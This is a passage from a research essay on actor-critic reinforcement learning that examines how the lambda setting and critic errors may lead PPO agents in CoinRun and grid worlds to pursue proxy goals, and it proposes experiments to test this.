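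Outside the training levels, each network's output depends on how it generalizes, and the two networks have different jobs. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line. To accept or reject a part, the actor only needs to know whether it is defective. To predict future reward, the critic needs to know how many parts are left. Something similar probably happened in CoinRun. Koch and colleagues suggest that the actor learned to go right because this is a simple rule in terms of actions. But to predict reward, the critic needs to know how close the agent is to it. The rule "go right" doesn't provide that information, while the end wall is a good sign of it.

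Garcin and colleagues compared PPO agents that had separate actor and critic networks to agents that had one shared network, using the Procgen games, which include CoinRun. The separate critic's internal features contained 35% more information about which training level the agent was in than the shared features did, while the separate actor's contained 20% less. Sharing layers doesn't guarantee that the actor and critic agree, because two output layers can use the same features differently. The actor and critic in the passable-wall test shared layers and still pursued different things.

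A critic trained on full outcomes can also contradict its policy. Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, studied AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by playing against itself and searching ahead. Its value predictions share layers with its policy and are trained on the final result of each game, as a critic's are at a critic lambda of 1. AlphaZero learned to play tic-tac-toe optimally, but in many positions its policy chose a winning move while its value prediction indicated a loss. The value errors were largest in positions it had rarely or never visited. AlphaZero's policy learns from search results rather than GAE, so this doesn't test the actor lambda, but it shows that the same kind of contradiction can arise without a low λ.

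An actor and a critic can also agree on the wrong goal. In another game from Koch and colleagues, the agent collects keys and gets a reward for each chest it opens. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key could earn a reward. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect keys it could never use. Koch and colleagues didn't test the critic's ratings in this game, but a critic that had learned to value every key would have rated this behaviour highly.

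### Did the actor learn to follow rising values?

At λ = 0 and with γ close to 1, a step with no reward gets a positive advantage estimate whenever the critic's prediction rises noticeably. At low λ, the actor may therefore learn to move where value rises rather than stay where it is highest. In CoinRun, value rises toward the right, and the actor gets no practice at staying by the wall because the level ends as soon as the actor picks up the coin. This could explain why the actor keeps going once the wall is open.

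But sampled returns also reward moving right. Suppose there is no discounting, and the chance of getting the coin is 0.80 from the agent's position and 0.82 from one step further right. With an accurate critic, the step right has an advantage of 0.82 − 0.80 = 0.02 at λ = 0. At λ = 1, the attempts in which the agent takes that step earn an average reward of 0.82, so the average advantage is again 0.02. Neither setting trains the agent to stop at the wall. The hypothesis fits what the agent did, but it gives no reason to expect different behavior at λ = 1.

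The passable-wall test also counts against the stronger claim that the actor always moves toward higher predictions. The critic's prediction was highest just before the wall, so such an actor would have turned back. The actor had apparently learned to move in the direction in which value rose during training, and it kept moving that way when value no longer rose.

λ could still make a difference if the critic made errors on the training levels. Suppose the true chance of success is 0.90 on open ground and 0.95 once the end wall is in view, but the critic predicts 0.70 on open ground. At λ = 0, a step that brings the wall into view looks 0.25 better than standing still, when it is really only 0.05 better. At λ = 1, the average difference is the correct 0.05. A low λ would then train the actor five times as strongly to bring the wall into view. That would be an inherited error, but it would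 draw the actor toward what the critic rates highest, so it can't explain why the two came apart.

### When a few coins move during training

Koch and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly, instead of by the wall, in 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of levels. As this share rose, the agents became less likely to ignore the coin and run to the end.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, describe 2% as enough to prevent the failure in CoinRun, but they found different thresholds when they trained PPO agents in three small grid worlds. In two of these, agents kept pursuing the proxy until about 10% of training levels separated it from the real goal. In the third, about 1% was enough.

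They also prove that training may not rule out the proxy when few levels separate it from the goal. Suppose the return in any level is between 0 and 1, and a share α of levels separates the goal from the proxy. A policy that pursues only the proxy then loses at most α in average return. If training stops at any policy within ε of the best, it may stop at the proxy policy when α is no larger than ε. To address this, Abdel Sadek and colleagues used training methods that find the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return and present them more often. These methods usually lowered the threshold but did not always prevent the failure.

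The proof concerns how much reward is at stake. The λ setting affects how much of that difference in reward reaches the actor, because the actor's updates now use the critic's predictions in the separating levels. If those predictions don't account for the coin, the actor can inherit the error.

Suppose the agent has already run past the coin, which is 10 steps back, while the end wall is 5 steps ahead. If it goes back, it gets a reward of 1 and the level ends. If it goes on, it stays at the wall and gets nothing. The critic ignores the coin, so it predicts 1 at the wall and 0.8 everywhere else. With γ = 0.999 and the choice at the start of a 256-step rollout, the average estimates before subtracting the baseline are:

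| | Go back for the coin | Go on to the wall |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.95 | 0.919 | 0.943 |
| λ = 0.99 | 0.974 | 0.907 |
| λ = 1 | 0.991 | 0.774 |
| λ = 1, with the whole level in the rollout | 0.991 | 0 |

At λ = 0.95, the actor learns to leave the coin behind. At 0.99 it learns to go back, but the difference between the estimates is only about 7% of the true difference.

Even with λ = 1, a 256-step rollout passes only about a fifth of the difference on to the actor, because the agent is still at the wall when the rollout stops and the estimate includes the critic's mistaken prediction for that state. Armstrong and colleagues give CoinRun's time limit as 1,000 steps. An ordinary level may end in 35 steps, but a level in which the agent misses the coin can last much longer than the rollout. The actor therefore depends most on the critic in the levels that could train it to pursue the coin.

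Long levels also give the critic more training steps in which to correct its errors. Suppose 2% of training levels have a moved coin, and the agent misses it in 40% of those and waits at the wall until time runs out. These levels would make up less than 1% of the total but supply nearly a fifth of all training steps. This may be one reason so few moved coins had a visible effect. With a critic lambda of 0.95, though, the targets for these states come mostly from the critic's own predictions, so the correction would be slow.

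In this example, the actor and critic agree when λ is low because both ignore the coin. A high λ lets the actor learn to fetch the coin before the critic learns to value it, so for a time the two disagree and only the actor correctly pursues the coin.

### How to test the effect of λ

No published study appears to vary λ and measure whether the actor and the critic come to favor different things. Two recent papers come close. One of them, *WCM* (2026), a paper on training robot-control models, replaced the critic's predictions with zero in an existing training method. When performance in familiar settings was comparable, the modified method did better in unfamiliar ones, which suggests that the critic had contributed to overfitting. But the change also removed the critic as a baseline, so it doesn't isolate the effect of λ. The paper also measured task performance, not what the actor and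 the critic each rated highest.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 298 PPO agents in mazes and recorded which of two objects each agent reached first. Shape usually influenced the choice more than colour, and goals learned early in training persisted after training on a new goal. All the agents had λ = 0.9, and the study measured only the actor's choices. In a similar maze test by Koch and colleagues, colour mattered more than shape: an agent trained to find a yellow gem preferred a yellow star to a red gem. Because such preferences vary with the network and the task, a test of λ would need several runs and preferably more than one game.

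A direct test in CoinRun could vary three things:

- the actor lambda, at 0.8, 0.95 and 1
- the share of training levels with a moved coin, at 0%, 2% and 10%
- whether the actor and the critic share layers

The critic lambda should stay at 1, so that changing the actor lambda doesn't directly change the critic's targets. Levels should also be short enough, or rollouts long enough, for most levels to finish within a rollout. Otherwise the actor would still inherit critic errors at λ = 1. Five runs of each combination would make 90 runs, or about 2,700 GPU-hours at the 30 GPU-hours per run that Koch and colleagues report. The grid worlds of Abdel Sadek and colleagues are simpler and should need much less computation.

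The test should measure the critic's error on training levels, which the original experiment did not do. Researchers could measure it by restarting repeatedly from the same state, as with a simulated robot. For the actor, they could repeat the passable-wall test and place coins well away from the usual path, since an agent that only moves right picks up more than half of randomly placed coins.

Measuring agreement is harder than it looks. Grupen and colleagues turn the value predictions into a second policy, which gives action $a$ the probability

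$$\pi_v(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{V(s'_a)}}{\sum_b e^{V(s'_b)}}$$

where $s'_a$ is the state that follows $a$. They then compute the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between the actual policy and this one. In CoinRun, however, a single step may change the critic's prediction by only 0.02. Suppose there are two actions and the critic favors moving right by that amount. $\pi_v$ then moves right 50.5% of the time. If the actor moves right 99% of the time, the divergence is 0.63, although the two agree on the better action. If the critic favors moving left by 0.02 instead, the divergence is 0.65. The measure hardly distinguishes agreement from disagreement when predictions are this close. It would be better to count how often the actor's most likely action leads to the state that the critic rates highest.

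If no training coins move, changing λ should have no consistent effect on what happens at the passable wall. Individual runs may differ, because λ changes the noise in the updates and the states the actor visits. But if actors stopped at the wall more often as λ fell, even when their critics were accurate on the training levels, the explanation based on unvisited states would be wrong or incomplete.

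With 2% of coins moved, if the critic neglects the coin, actors trained at λ = 0.8 should neglect it more often than actors trained at λ = 1, and should agree with their critics more. If the critic has instead learned to value the coin, this effect should disappear.

Comparing shared and separate layers would show whether the critic also influences the actor through common features. If the actor and critic agreed more often when they shared layers, even at λ = 1 with finished levels, the features would be the likely cause. The critic could also affect which experience the actor collects. When Garcin and colleagues gave a separate critic an extra training objective, the actor visited different states, but its network didn't become better at extracting the information the critic uses. A careful test would therefore also record which states each actor visits.

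A smaller experiment could start from a trained agent. Researchers would open the end wall, remove the coin and continue to train the actor while keeping the critic fixed. Suppose the critic predicts 1 at the wall and 0.8 beyond it. At λ = 0 and γ = 0.999, stepping through the wall has an advantage of about −0.20, compared with about −0.001 for staying, so the actor should learn to stop where the critic's prediction is highest. At λ = 1, if every level is played to the end, both choices earn nothing and get the same advantage, so the actor would have no systematic reason to stop.
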